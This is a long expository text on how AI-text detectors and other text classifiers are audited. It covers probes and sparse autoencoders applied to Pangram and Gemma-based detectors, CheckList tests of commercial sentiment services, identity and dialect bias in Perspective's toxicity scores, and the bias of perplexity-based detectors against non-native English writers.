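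### Probes inside Pangram's detector

Researchers usually use a probe, a simple classifier they train on the activations to predict some property of the text. A linear probe has the same form as the two-word spam filter, but with a weight for each number in the list of activations, h, instead of for each word. Training the probe does not change the network. If the probe does well on new texts, the activations must contain information about the property in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

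In June 2026, Masrour and colleagues published the results of probing Pangram 3.3.2. They ran held-out texts from Pangram's usual sources through the network and saved the activations at every second layer. For each layer, they trained a linear probe on 400 texts to distinguish human from AI writing and tested it on another 100. The probe classified 83 of them correctly after layer 2 and all 100 at layer 24. The early result did not surprise them, because simple classifiers that only count words often do reasonably well at this task. With 100 test texts, both figures are rough, and the true accuracy after layer 2 could easily be from 75 to 90 percent.

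Masrour and colleagues were surprised to see that AI texts clustered by the model that had written them. Early versions of Pangram had a separate component for naming the model, but the company had dropped that task long before, and the training data for version 3.3.2 had no labels for it. The researchers trained a probe to choose among six model families (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek), using 500 texts from each. At the best layer, the probe was right 91 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for random guessing.

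On version 3.2, the same probe's accuracy rose in the early layers and then declined after layer 12, while on versions 3.1 and 3.3.2 it stayed high. Yet version 3.2 was better than 3.1 at telling human from AI writing in the company's internal tests. A detector can therefore work well without keeping much information about model families in its later layers. This is some reason to doubt that version 3.3.2 depends on that information, but 3.3.2 is a different network and may work differently.

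Masrour and colleagues also tested about 1,900 AI texts that other programs had altered to avoid detection. Pangram has trouble with some of these texts, but a probe on its activations distinguished human, ordinary AI and altered AI writing with 98 percent accuracy. The researchers suspect that the network represents the difference but loses it when reducing everything to one score. If so, activations can contain information that would improve the score but that the network doesn't use.

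### What a probe might have learned by itself

If the spam filter's activations also recorded whether "winner" occurs, a probe could recover that fact every time, even though the filter gives the word a weight of zero. Probes show that information is present in the activations, but a developer needs other evidence to determine whether the filter relies on it.

A probe can also be accurate because it has learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they created a control task by giving every word a random tag, so that "dog" might always have tag 7 and "ran" always tag 31. A probe can learn these tags only by memorizing which tag goes with which word. They call the difference between a probe's accuracy on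 parts of speech and its accuracy on the control task selectivity.

| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The neural probe could memorize nearly anything, so its 97.3 percent accuracy is poor evidence that ELMo had learned parts of speech. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, low selectivity leaves it unclear whether a probe has used the property or something irrelevant. Judging layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on parts of speech with ELMo's first layer than with its second (97.2 versus 96.6 percent), but its selectivity was higher with the second, perhaps because the word itself is easier to identify from the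 first.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that a probe's success on random tags is due only to the probe itself. The objection is reasonable, because each random tag depends on the word it is assigned to, and the activations contain information about which word that is. The probe can use this information, so its success can come partly from the activations.

Memorization is probably not a serious problem for Pangram's results. A linear probe with 5,120 weights can fit almost any labels on 400 training texts, but memorizing random labels for whole texts would not help it classify new texts, since no text occurs twice. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a control with shuffled labels on networks trained on artificial sequences. Probes for a yes-or-no property scored about 50 percent when the labels were shuffled between sequences and nearly 100 percent with the real labels.

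A more serious possibility is that the information did not come from the classifier's task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, selected the MNLI pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense. A classifier trained only on these pairs can't use tense to choose a label, because tense never varies. The researchers then probed the trained classifiers for tense, using other sentences. For one classifier design, the probe was right 82.8 percent of the time, compared with 82.9 percent when the classifier had trained on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs. Guessing would have given 50 percent.

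Much of this information came from word vectors learned in earlier, general training. When Ravichander and colleagues started a classifier of the same design with random word vectors instead, accuracy fell by about 20 points. Pangram's information about model families may also predate fine-tuning, because its underlying language model could already have distinguished these styles. Masrour and colleagues compared versions of Pangram with one another but not with that underlying model.

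### Removing the information

To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers can remove it from the activations and let the network finish its calculation. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this to BERT. They trained a linear probe for a property and then erased the direction it used. If w is the probe's list of weights, scaled to length 1, the new activations are

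h′ = h − (w·h)w.

A new probe may still find the property elsewhere, so the researchers repeated the procedure until no linear probe did better than always giving the most common answer. *Refit the Probe* makes the same point about stopping too soon in its title, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test".

In the spam filter, a message with "free" and "winner" but not "meeting" has the activations (1, 0, 1). Erasing the third number leaves the sum z at 1.5 because the filter ignores "winner". But "winner" occurs only alongside "free" in the training data, so the probe might put equal weight on both words. Erasing the probe's direction then changes the activations to (0, 0, 0) and lowers z to −1.0. A developer could wrongly conclude that the filter relies on "winner", when z fell because "free" was also erased.

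Elazar and colleagues used two checks against such mistakes. They erased the same number of random directions, to see how much harm any removal does. They also gave BERT back the erased property as an explicit label and briefly retrained its last step, to see whether losing that property could account for the damage. The task was to predict words that BERT could see, and all figures are percentages:

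| Property erased | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction before | After erasing the property | After erasing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Grammatical role | 76.0 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

BERT clearly used information about parts of speech. Restoring this information after erasing it also restored BERT's accuracy, so the erasure probably had not mainly destroyed something else. A probe could identify the starts of phrases 85 percent of the time, but erasing that information did not reduce BERT's accuracy. Erasing grammatical roles cut accuracy to 7.1 percent, but this result is hard to interpret because the erasure removed 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and removing as many random directions was nearly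 as destructive.

Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between how accurately a probe detected a property and how much removing that property hurt the model's performance. Six cases are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the result for phrase boundaries is enough to show that a model does not necessarily use a property that a probe can detect accurately. Whether a model uses a property can also depend on the task. When BERT had to predict hidden words, erasing phrase boundaries lowered its accuracy by about one point.

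Pangram's developers could run the same test by erasing the directions that distinguish model families and checking whether the human-or-AI score changes more than it does after erasing random directions. Masrour and colleagues don't report doing this.

### Splitting activations into features

A developer can probe only for properties she has thought of. Sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, produce a list of candidates from the activations themselves.

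The individual numbers in an activation vector are poor candidates because many of them respond to several unrelated patterns. The usual explanation is that a network represents more patterns than it has numbers in a layer, so the patterns have to share. An SAE rewrites the vector x as a longer list of features f, most of them zero for any given token, and then rebuilds x from that list:

f = σ(W₁x + b₁), x̂ = W₂f + b₂.

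Here σ is a function that sets negative numbers to zero, and training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂. In its basic form, training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (the sum of the absolute values in f).

The first part is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes features for being active. For example, take the vector (3, 4) and let λ be 0.1. Two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild it exactly with activations of 3 and 4, for a penalty of 0.7. A single feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) can also rebuild it exactly, with an activation of 5 and a penalty of 0.5. If vectors in this direction are common, training will favour the single feature.

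Researchers hope that each such direction corresponds to one pattern a person could name. The formula does not guarantee this, because the penalty depends only on how many features are active and how strongly.

### A detector built from named features

Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, used SAEs to turn a neural detector into one that people can read. They work at the University of Pennsylvania and Google DeepMind, and they started with Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model with roughly two billion weights. The procedure has five steps:

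1. Fine-tune Gemma to tell human from AI text.
2. Train an SAE on the detector's activations at each of four layers, starting from SAEs that Google had already published. Each SAE has 16,384 features, which makes about 65,000 altogether.
3. Have another language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, name each feature. It sees excerpts from ten documents that activate the feature to different degrees, with the relevant tokens marked, and writes a description of at most 20 words.
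4. Test the name. Gemini receives the description and 50 documents and predicts how strongly each document activates the feature. The name's score is the rank correlation between the predictions and the truth. Features that score below 0.7 are discarded.
5. Fit a logistic regression to the remaining features, with a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero.

The result works like the two-word spam filter, with features in place of words. Each feature's contribution is its weight multiplied by its highest activation anywhere in the text, and the contributions add up to the score. In one published example, from a version built on the original Gemma, a review written by GPT-4o had contributions totalling +2.22 towards AI and −0.18 towards human. With a starting bias of −0.51, the score was about 1.5, which is an AI probability of 82 percent. The largest single contribution, +0.27, came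 from a feature for "innovative" and similar words. Without that feature, the probability would have been about 78 percent.

Dugan and colleagues trained the detectors on COLING, a collection of human-written texts and texts from 41 language models. They report accuracy as F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged texts that are AI-written) and recall R (the share of AI-written texts that the detector flags) as 2PR/(P + R). If half the texts are AI-written, a detector that flags everything has an F1 of 66.7 percent.

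| Detector | F1 on held-out COLING texts | F1 on COLING's unseen test set |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned neural detector | 98.0 | 75.2 |
| Named features of that detector | 96.8 | 75.4 |
| Named features of the original Gemma, with further-trained SAEs | 91.0 | 92.2 |
| Named features of the original Gemma, with the published SAEs | 89.4 | 80.9 |
| Hand-made style features, such as punctuation and parts of speech | 77.9 | 72.0 |

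Replacing the neural detector with a readable version barely lowered the F1 score. But two detectors with equal F1 scores can still make different decisions, or make the same decisions for different reasons. On another dataset, RAID, with the false positive rate held at 5 percent, the neural detector caught 74.9 percent of AI texts and the readable version caught 64.5 percent. A classifier that can use combinations of features recovered most of the difference on strict measures like this one. The neural detector therefore probably uses combinations that a simple sum of features leaves out, like the spam filter's unit for "free" and "meeting" together.

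The detector with an F1 of 92.2 uses features from the original Gemma, which had not been fine-tuned to detect anything, so it replaces the neural detector without explaining it. A company could reasonably use it instead, but the company would not learn from it why the neural detector had flagged a particular essay.

Dugan and colleagues suggest that Gemma had already learned to represent AI writing during its general training. Fine-tuning may then have made the detector depend on peculiarities of the COLING data, which would explain why its F1 fell from 98.0 to 75.2 on new texts. But the readable replacement also relies on such peculiarities. With the published SAEs, its top features included HTML code and the standard wording of software licences, which look like signs of where a text came from. The new texts also differ less from the training data than they might seem to, since some come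 from the same sources, such as Wikipedia.

### Double colons in peer reviews

Dugan and colleagues also trained detectors on reviews of papers submitted to two AI conferences. The data contain about 106,000 human reviews from 2016 to 2024 and AI-written reviews to match. Every detector they trained was nearly perfect on held-out reviews, even the one with hand-made style features. This made them suspect that something in the data gave the answer away, so they looked at the features with the largest effects:

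| Name of the feature (shortened) | Favours | Human reviews with it | AI reviews with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double colons after bold section headers | AI | 11 | 54,293 |
| Opening square bracket in a list | AI | 7 | 22,541 |
| The word "potential" | AI | 15,012 | 92,929 |
| "I" at the start of a sentence | human | 78,205 | 10,209 |
| "Seem" or "seems" to express an opinion | human | 59,993 | 1,133 |
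| Closing parenthesis followed by a full stop | human | 45,779 | 30 |

The double colons are remarkable partly because Dugan and colleagues had put identical bold headers into the human and AI reviews to make such formatting less useful for telling them apart. The feature is an almost perfect sign of AI writing in this dataset, but the detector relies on it only moderately. Setting it to zero lowers the score by 0.67 on average, which roughly halves the estimated odds that a review is AI-written. A feature for questions that ask for more detail has a larger effect, 1.0, although it also occurs in 1,400 human reviews. Even in a readable detector, how strongly a feature is associated with AI writing is a poor guide to how much the score depends on it.

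It is harder to decide whether the double colons are a shortcut than it was for insults in toxic comments, because "AI-written" describes where a text came from, and no punctuation mark is part of that meaning. A developer can instead ask whether double colons would still indicate AI writing outside the dataset. If GPT-4o puts them after headers whenever it writes a review, they are good evidence, at least until OpenAI changes the model. If they came from the dataset builders' prompts or from the software that assembled the reviews, a detector that relies on them will miss AI reviews produced in any other way. The counts fit both explanations. To distinguish between them, the developer could generate new reviews with different prompts and check the unprocessed output for double colons.

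*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reports a similar pattern in another dataset. One SAE feature was fairly good at telling human text from ChatGPT's, but it mostly responded to punctuation. The AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. The paper calls this a spurious correlation, which seems right, since a final space more likely comes from how somebody copied the text than from how people write. Dugan and colleagues object to treating all formatting this way and argue that a quirk that appears consistently in AI text across contexts may be fair evidence. They would let the detector's provider decide case by case, which is sensible, though the provider would need data from several contexts to decide well.

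The features that count towards a human author deserve the same attention. A rather formal reviewer may avoid "I", never write "seems" and never end a sentence with a parenthesis, so none of these features would count in that reviewer's favour. A developer who saw the list could test the detector on reviews by formal writers before an editor accused one of them.

### Whether the named features matter

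A feature's name is useful only if the pattern it describes is what changes the score. Dugan and colleagues tested this by having Gemini rewrite documents to remove one named feature at a time and change nothing else. They compared the resulting change in the score with the feature's importance, which is how much the score changes when the feature is set to zero in the regression. They used 1,000 documents from each dataset and about 16,000 to 40,000 rewrites for each detector.

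For the peer reviews, the rank correlation between a feature's importance and the effect of rewriting was between 0.69 and 0.81, depending on the detector and on whether it used only well-named features. Importance and the rewriting effect had the same sign for 89 to 99 percent of the features. On COLING, the correlation was only 0.36 to 0.62, and the signs agreed for 60 to 81 percent of the features, compared with about 50 percent by chance. Dugan and colleagues attribute the weaker agreement on COLING to features that represent punctuation and the ends of sentences, which a rewrite can hardly remove without changing the text's meaning.

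Even when the two score changes have a high rank correlation, they can differ in size. Setting one feature, which responds to the word "is", to zero lowered the score by 0.30 on average, while rewriting the text to remove the feature lowered it by 0.91. The rewrites probably removed other things as well, as the edits in UNMASK did. In the readable version of the GPT-4o review detector, a rewrite changed the intended feature by 74 percent of its typical activation and each other active feature by 14 percent. With about 50 features active in a review, the unintended changes can add up.

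This experiment also measured the score of the readable detector, not the neural network it came from. The result is good evidence that the names describe what the regression responds to, at least for peer reviews. To learn whether the neural detector relies on double colons, a developer would have to make the same edits and record the neural detector's score. She could also subtract the feature from the network's activations and run the later layers on the result, much as Elazar and colleagues did with parts of speech.

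In a further test, Dugan and colleagues found that rewriting guided by the listed features changed more of the detector's verdicts than general rewriting did. They take this as a sign, though not proof, that the lists include most of what matters. The result also means that a published list could help people evade the detector.

### Names that are wrong or too broad

Dugan and colleagues give the example of a feature that responds to "Tom" only when it follows "Hello", in data where every "Tom" happens to follow "Hello". Gemini would probably call it a feature for "Tom", and the name would get a perfect score when tested. To check informally how common such overly broad names are, Dugan and colleagues had language models turn some of the names into search formulas, then compared what the formulas found with what activated the features. About half the names were essentially exact, and the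 rest were too broad to varying degrees.

A feature's name could mislead a person accused of using AI. If the detector flags the word "potential" as evidence against her, she may reasonably assume that the word always counts against her, but the feature might respond to it only in certain phrases.

Some feature names are wrong altogether. *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues, 2025) applied the published SAEs to the original Gemma-2-2B and looked for features that distinguish human from AI texts in COLING. Two features worked across many kinds of text. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of feature names, connects one with "mathematical expressions" and the other with "keywords on diabetes". Kuznetsov and colleagues artificially strengthened each feature while Gemma was writing and had GPT-4o describe how the output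 changed. Strengthening the supposed mathematical feature made sentences more complicated, and strengthening the supposed diabetes feature made the text more assertive, as if it were displaying knowledge. But when they read the texts that most activated the supposed diabetes feature, they thought it responded to factual contradictions.

These three accounts of one feature need not conflict, because a feature can respond strongly to one thing, respond weakly to many others, and affect the model's writing in yet another way. To understand a detector, its developers need to know what activates the feature in the texts it judges. A catalogue compiled from other texts may not show this. Strengthening the feature while Gemma writes doesn't show it either, since that reveals the feature's effect on Gemma's writing, not on a detector's score.

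Kuznetsov and colleagues also found traces of processing in the COLING data. Many human texts have a space before each comma, and some have commas at the start of a line, while GPT-4o's texts nearly always contain double line breaks. The team found that few of the features that respond to text length and odd punctuation were among the most useful for detection. That finding covers only their own features, so the neural detector that Dugan and colleagues trained on the same data could still have used such traces to reach its score of 98.0 on held-out texts.

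Developers can check some of the names given to features. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a program for inspecting text classifiers. It displays passages that activate a feature, the classifier's mistakes on those texts, and how the predicted probabilities vary with the feature's activation. Developers can also enter their own text to see whether it activates the feature. For example, a developer who doubts the name "Tom" can enter a text that contains "Tom" but not "Hello". The relationship between activation and probability is only an association.

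### Whether SAEs add anything to ordinary probes

Kantamneni and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs recover the concepts a language model uses, they should help with a practical task. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification datasets and trained probes on the activations of Gemma-2-9B, a larger model in the same series. Some probes used SAE features and others used the activations directly.

Kantamneni and colleagues compared how two imaginary researchers would do on new examples. One had only the ordinary methods, and the other could also use SAE probes. For each dataset, both chose whichever of their methods did best on a validation set. The second researcher chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets but did slightly worse on average. SAE probes gave no overall advantage when there were few training examples, when one label was rare, or when some labels were wrong.

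They often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. One feature recognised the English phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the texts into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature did not respond to the French phrase. The feature's name referred to living rooms but not to this limitation.

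Earlier work at Anthropic reported a small advantage for SAE probes, but Kantamneni and colleagues found that the choice of comparison could produce such an advantage. Their SAE probes normally used only the last token of a text and beat the ordinary methods on 2.2 percent of the datasets. That share rose to 19.6 percent when the SAE probes could use every token, then fell to 8.7 percent when the ordinary probes also had a good way to use every token.

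SAEs made faults in datasets easier to find, but ordinary probes found the same ones. Kantamneni and colleagues first noticed the difference between full stops and spaces through an SAE feature. When they later applied an ordinary probe to 2.8 million tokens of other text, it also responded most to punctuation. The SAE was more convenient because its features already had names and examples. An SAE can also separate several patterns, while an ordinary probe combines all the useful patterns into one direction.

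These results are evidence against using SAEs to make probes more accurate. They are weaker evidence against using SAEs to explain a classifier, since a readable list of patterns can be useful even if it doesn't improve accuracy. Kantamneni and colleagues concede that even a model's true concepts might give probes little advantage. They also mention a study in which Marks and colleagues used SAE features to find and remove a bias in a classifier. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes that the favourable and unfavourable studies differ in their models, features, classifiers and comparisons, so they don't necessarily contradict each other.

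The most impressive result in the study by Dugan and colleagues, an F1 of 92.2, falls short of the same standard. Their main comparison includes a fine-tuned detector and hand-made style features, but not an ordinary probe on the original Gemma's activations. If such a probe did equally well on the unseen texts, Gemma's general training would explain the result, and the SAEs would have contributed only the names.

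## Testing deployed classifiers from the outside

Probes and sparse autoencoders need a classifier's activations, which companies that sell classifiers rarely share. Customers, researchers and people accused of using AI can usually only submit texts and record the scores, as deBoer did with Pangram's detector.

An auditor can test whether a classifier relies on a pattern by giving it matched pairs, which are texts that differ in a single respect, like the original and edited texts in UNMASK. She can also collect harmless messages from several groups of senders and compare how often a spam filter flags each group's messages. This shows which groups the mistakes affect, but not which pattern causes them, because the groups' messages differ in many ways.

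### CheckList and commercial sentiment services

In *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues turned such tests into a general method called CheckList. It borrows from software engineering, where testers often check what a program does without reading its code. The tester lists abilities the task requires, such as handling negation or typing errors, and writes tests for each. Some tests use simple sentences with an obvious label, like "I didn't love the food". Others make an edit that should not change the label, such as replacing one city with another. A third kind makes an edit that should move the score in only one direction. For example, adding "You are lame" to a tweet about an airline should not make the classifier rate the tweet as more positive. Templates with interchangeable words can produce hundreds of examples for one test.

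Ribeiro and colleagues tried this in November 2019 on three commercial services that classify text as positive, negative or neutral. The table shows the share of examples each service failed. When a test edited the text, they counted a change in the score as a failure only if it was more than 0.1.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious opinions, such as "That cabin crew is extraordinary" | 4.0% | 15.0% | 2.8% |
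| Replacing one place name with another | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Adding a random link or user name | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% |
| Adding a negative phrase, such as "You are lame" | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |
| Negated criticism, such as "The food is not poor" | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |
| Negation at the end, such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% |

The place-name and link tests compare matched pairs of tweets, so they show directly that the services rely on those features, at least for the tweets in the test. The failure rates don't show how often customers get wrong answers, because people may seldom write sentences like those in the last row. A classifier with high ordinary accuracy can still fail these tests. A BERT classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues tested alongside the services correctly classified 91.5 percent of the film-review sentences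 that contained a negation, but it failed 84.8 percent of the examples in the last row.

The method was also useful to a team that knew its classifier well. Ribeiro and colleagues spent about five hours with the Microsoft team behind one of the services, which had already tested its classifier on public and in-house benchmarks, including some for negation. The team thought of roughly 30 tests, ran about 20 of them, and found many faults it had not known about. In a separate experiment, 18 people each spent two hours testing a classifier that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Those who worked without CheckList found 2.2 significant faults on average, compared with 6.2 for those who had its list of abilities and its templates.

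Passing a test is much weaker evidence than failing one. All three services correctly labeled sentences such as "I am a black woman" neutral, but Ribeiro and colleagues warn that this shows only that the services are not unfair enough to fail a very simple test. The BERT classifier failed it, labeling such sentences negative when they contained "black", "gay", "lesbian" or "atheist" and positive when they contained "Asian" or "straight".

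### How Jigsaw traced a fault to its data

Perspective, a free service that scores comments for toxicity, is probably the deployed classifier that outsiders have examined most thoroughly. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017. According to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and publishers such as the New York Times built it into their comment systems.

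Jigsaw's own researchers described one of the best-known faults in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017). They reported that early toxicity classifiers they had trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages gave unreasonably high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3 percent of the toxic training comments but only 0.5 percent of all training comments. If about a tenth of the training comments were toxic, as in their test data, more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic.

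To measure the problem, they put about 50 identity terms into templates such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [term]". This gave them 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. For each term, they compared the false positive rate with the rate for the whole set. They then added up the differences, so a classifier with the same false positive rate for every term would score zero.

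Their repair was to add harmless uses of the affected words. They took 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, enough to make each term no more typical of toxic comments than of comments in general. They did this separately for short and long comments, because toxic comments tend to be short. As a control, they trained other classifiers with 4,620 randomly chosen passages. They trained ten copies of each version:

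| Version | Total difference in false positive rates | AUC on ordinary comments |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 74.1 | 0.960 |
| With random passages added | 77.7 | 0.957 |
| With passages containing the identity terms added | 52.9 | 0.959 |

If these totals cover all ten copies, as they presumably do, the typical term's rate was about 15 points from the overall rate before the repair and about 10 points after it. Comparison with the control gives good evidence that the imbalance caused part of the fault, because adding data helped only when it corrected the imbalance. Most of the difference remained after the repair. Dixon and colleagues could run this experiment only because they had the training data.

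Jigsaw continued the work with *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), which introduced 450,000 real comments labeled with the identities they mention. Matched pairs still exposed similar faults in toxicity classifiers. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of classifiers that labeled "Some people are gay" toxic but not "Some people are straight". Other pairs involve words that no list of identities would include. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019) reports a toxicity score of 0.90 for "I hate Justin Timberlake" and 0.69 for "I hate Rihanna".

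### Dialect, and labels that may be wrong

A classifier can also treat groups differently when the text doesn't mention them. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) tested Perspective on pairs of phrases with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in general American English. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6 percent for toxicity. "I saw his ass yesterday", which speakers of the dialect do not consider rude, scored 95 percent.

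Sap and colleagues then trained their own classifiers on tweets that paid workers had labeled, and used another program to estimate each tweet's dialect from its words. One classifier wrongly labeled 46.3 percent of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0 percent of those in English more typical of white users. Someone who compared only overall accuracy would have concluded that the classifier worked better on the tweets in African American English (94.3 versus 87.5 percent). Its accuracy was presumably higher on those tweets because the workers had labeled most of them offensive.

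The problem may have come from the labels. Sap and colleagues asked new workers whether tweets could offend anyone, counting "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. The average for tweets in African American English was 0.55 when workers saw only the text, and 0.44 when they also saw the tweet's likely dialect or its author's likely race. A classifier that learned the original labels perfectly would therefore also learn any errors workers made because they were unfamiliar with the dialect, and testing it on held-out tweets labeled by similar workers would not reveal them. Balancing the data for identity terms, as Dixon and colleagues did, would not correct these labels.

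The evidence about Perspective is less striking than the 46.3 percent figure, which describes a different classifier. Perspective's scores correlated with African American English at 0.31 in one of the two collections of labeled tweets and 0.45 in the other. In random tweets from two broader collections, the correlation was only 0.06 with dialect and 0.04 with authors who identified as African American. The broader collections are probably a better guide to ordinary use, but a classifier can make very large errors on particular phrases even when the average correlation is small.

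### A service that changed and is about to close

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Researchers used it to measure toxicity in online discussions in 50 of these papers, to evaluate language models in 61, and to remove toxic text from training data in 29.

Meanwhile Jigsaw kept retraining the classifier, with good reason, because slurs and coded language change. But it did not give researchers version numbers to cite or let them keep using an old version. It announced updates in an online group and admitted that the group could not cover all of them. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a popular set of sentence openings for testing language models, about 10,000 openings had changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 from non-toxic to toxic, so the number that counted as toxic had fallen by 49 percent. Rescoring also changed the order of the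 37 language models in a well-known toxicity ranking.

Such changes can distort a comparison even if every score was correct when it was produced. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) points out that many researchers scored their models' new output but reused the published scores for the openings. This mixes two versions of the classifier and can make a language model look less toxic than it would if one version had scored everything. The HANS experiments showed that a test result describes one trained model, and users of Perspective often could not tell which model they had tested.

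Outsiders also found differences they could not explain. *Toxic Bias* (2023) reports that Perspective rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages, and notes that researchers without access to the model must rely on its output. Hartmann and colleagues call such disparities "measurable but not explicable". For dialect, the cause could be the people who labeled the comments, their instructions, or the comments Jigsaw chose. Dixon and colleagues could separate such causes by changing the training data and retraining the model, which an outside auditor cannot do.

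Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day of service and cites lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. After the shutdown, researchers can still use these scores to compare error rates between groups, but nobody will be able to submit a new matched pair. Hartmann and colleagues therefore ask Jigsaw to release the models and the labeling instructions. They also concede that Perspective's faults are unusually well known because Jigsaw published so much about it, so the amount of criticism is not evidence that closed competitors are better.

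### Why early AI detectors flagged plain prose

With AI-text detectors, outsiders at first had an explanation as well as an error rate, because many of the early ones relied on perplexity. If a language model gives the words of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, each calculated from the words before it, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

Three words with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 have a perplexity of 4. If the writer replaces the first with a rarer word of probability 1/32 and the other probabilities stay the same, the perplexity rises to about 10. A detector that flags everything below 6 would flag only the plainer wording. Such a detector works to some extent because language models tend to write words to which language models assign high probability. People with a limited vocabulary also choose common words, so the detector is more likely to flag their writing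 too.

In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested seven popular detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61 percent of the TOEFL essays and 5 percent of the American ones as AI-generated. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and all seven flagged 18. Those 18 had lower perplexity than the rest.

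The two groups of writers differed in age and assigned task as well as first language, so Liang and colleagues also edited the essays. They asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, which raised the essays' perplexity and reduced the share flagged to 12 percent. When they had it simplify the American essays, the share flagged rose from 5 to 57 percent.

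The edit to the TOEFL essays is more convincing than the edit to the American essays. ChatGPT had partly rewritten the simplified American essays, so a detector that flagged them might have been responding to real signs of AI. Such signs can't explain why the detectors flagged the TOEFL essays less often after ChatGPT had edited them. The TOEFL result is good evidence that word choice affected the scores in the way the perplexity explanation predicts, although ChatGPT may have changed other things too.

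Schnell (2026) cautions in *Who Wrote This?* that these findings may not apply to current systems. The explanation for them doesn't automatically carry over either. In a perplexity detector, more predictable words always count as evidence of AI, because the designer chose that rule. In a trained classifier such as Pangram's, plain wording might count as evidence of AI or of a human author, or its effect might vary between texts, depending on what the network learned.

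*Style as a Confound* (2026) offers some evidence that detectors respond differently to style. It used 13 detectors to score 135,389 documents before and after professional editors had worked on them. Editing lowered the AI scores from some detectors and raised them from others, which suggests that unpolished English doesn't always look like AI writing. The changes were large enough to matter in practice for only seven of the 13. An auditor who knows that one detector penalises a certain style can't assume that another does.

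### Error rates of newer detectors

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and an older free one on 1,992 human passages from before 2020. The passages came from novels, news, blogs, résumés and two kinds of customer review. Four language models each wrote a counterpart to every passage. With the threshold at 0.5 for every detector, the results were:

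| Detector | Human passages flagged | AI passages missed, depending on the model that wrote them |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.00% | 1.3–2.7% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.11% | 2.7–37.3% |
| GPTZero | 0.71% | 0.3–2.9% |
| RoBERTa detector | 95.03% | 0.5–1.8% |

The free detector is a RoBERTa model that its developers fine-tuned on the output of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. At this threshold, it flags nearly everything, including the work of human novelists. Because it is a trained classifier, the simple explanation for perplexity detectors' mistakes doesn't apply to it. It may make mistakes because the passages are very different from its training data, but we can't tell from its error rates alone which patterns cause them.

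Jabarian and Imas also give results for thresholds they tuned separately for each detector and kind of text. Those results somewhat overstate the detectors' performance, because the thresholds were tuned on the test passages. The best threshold for Pangram was 0.0021 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels. A customer could not know these values in advance, so the figures for a fixed threshold are more useful.

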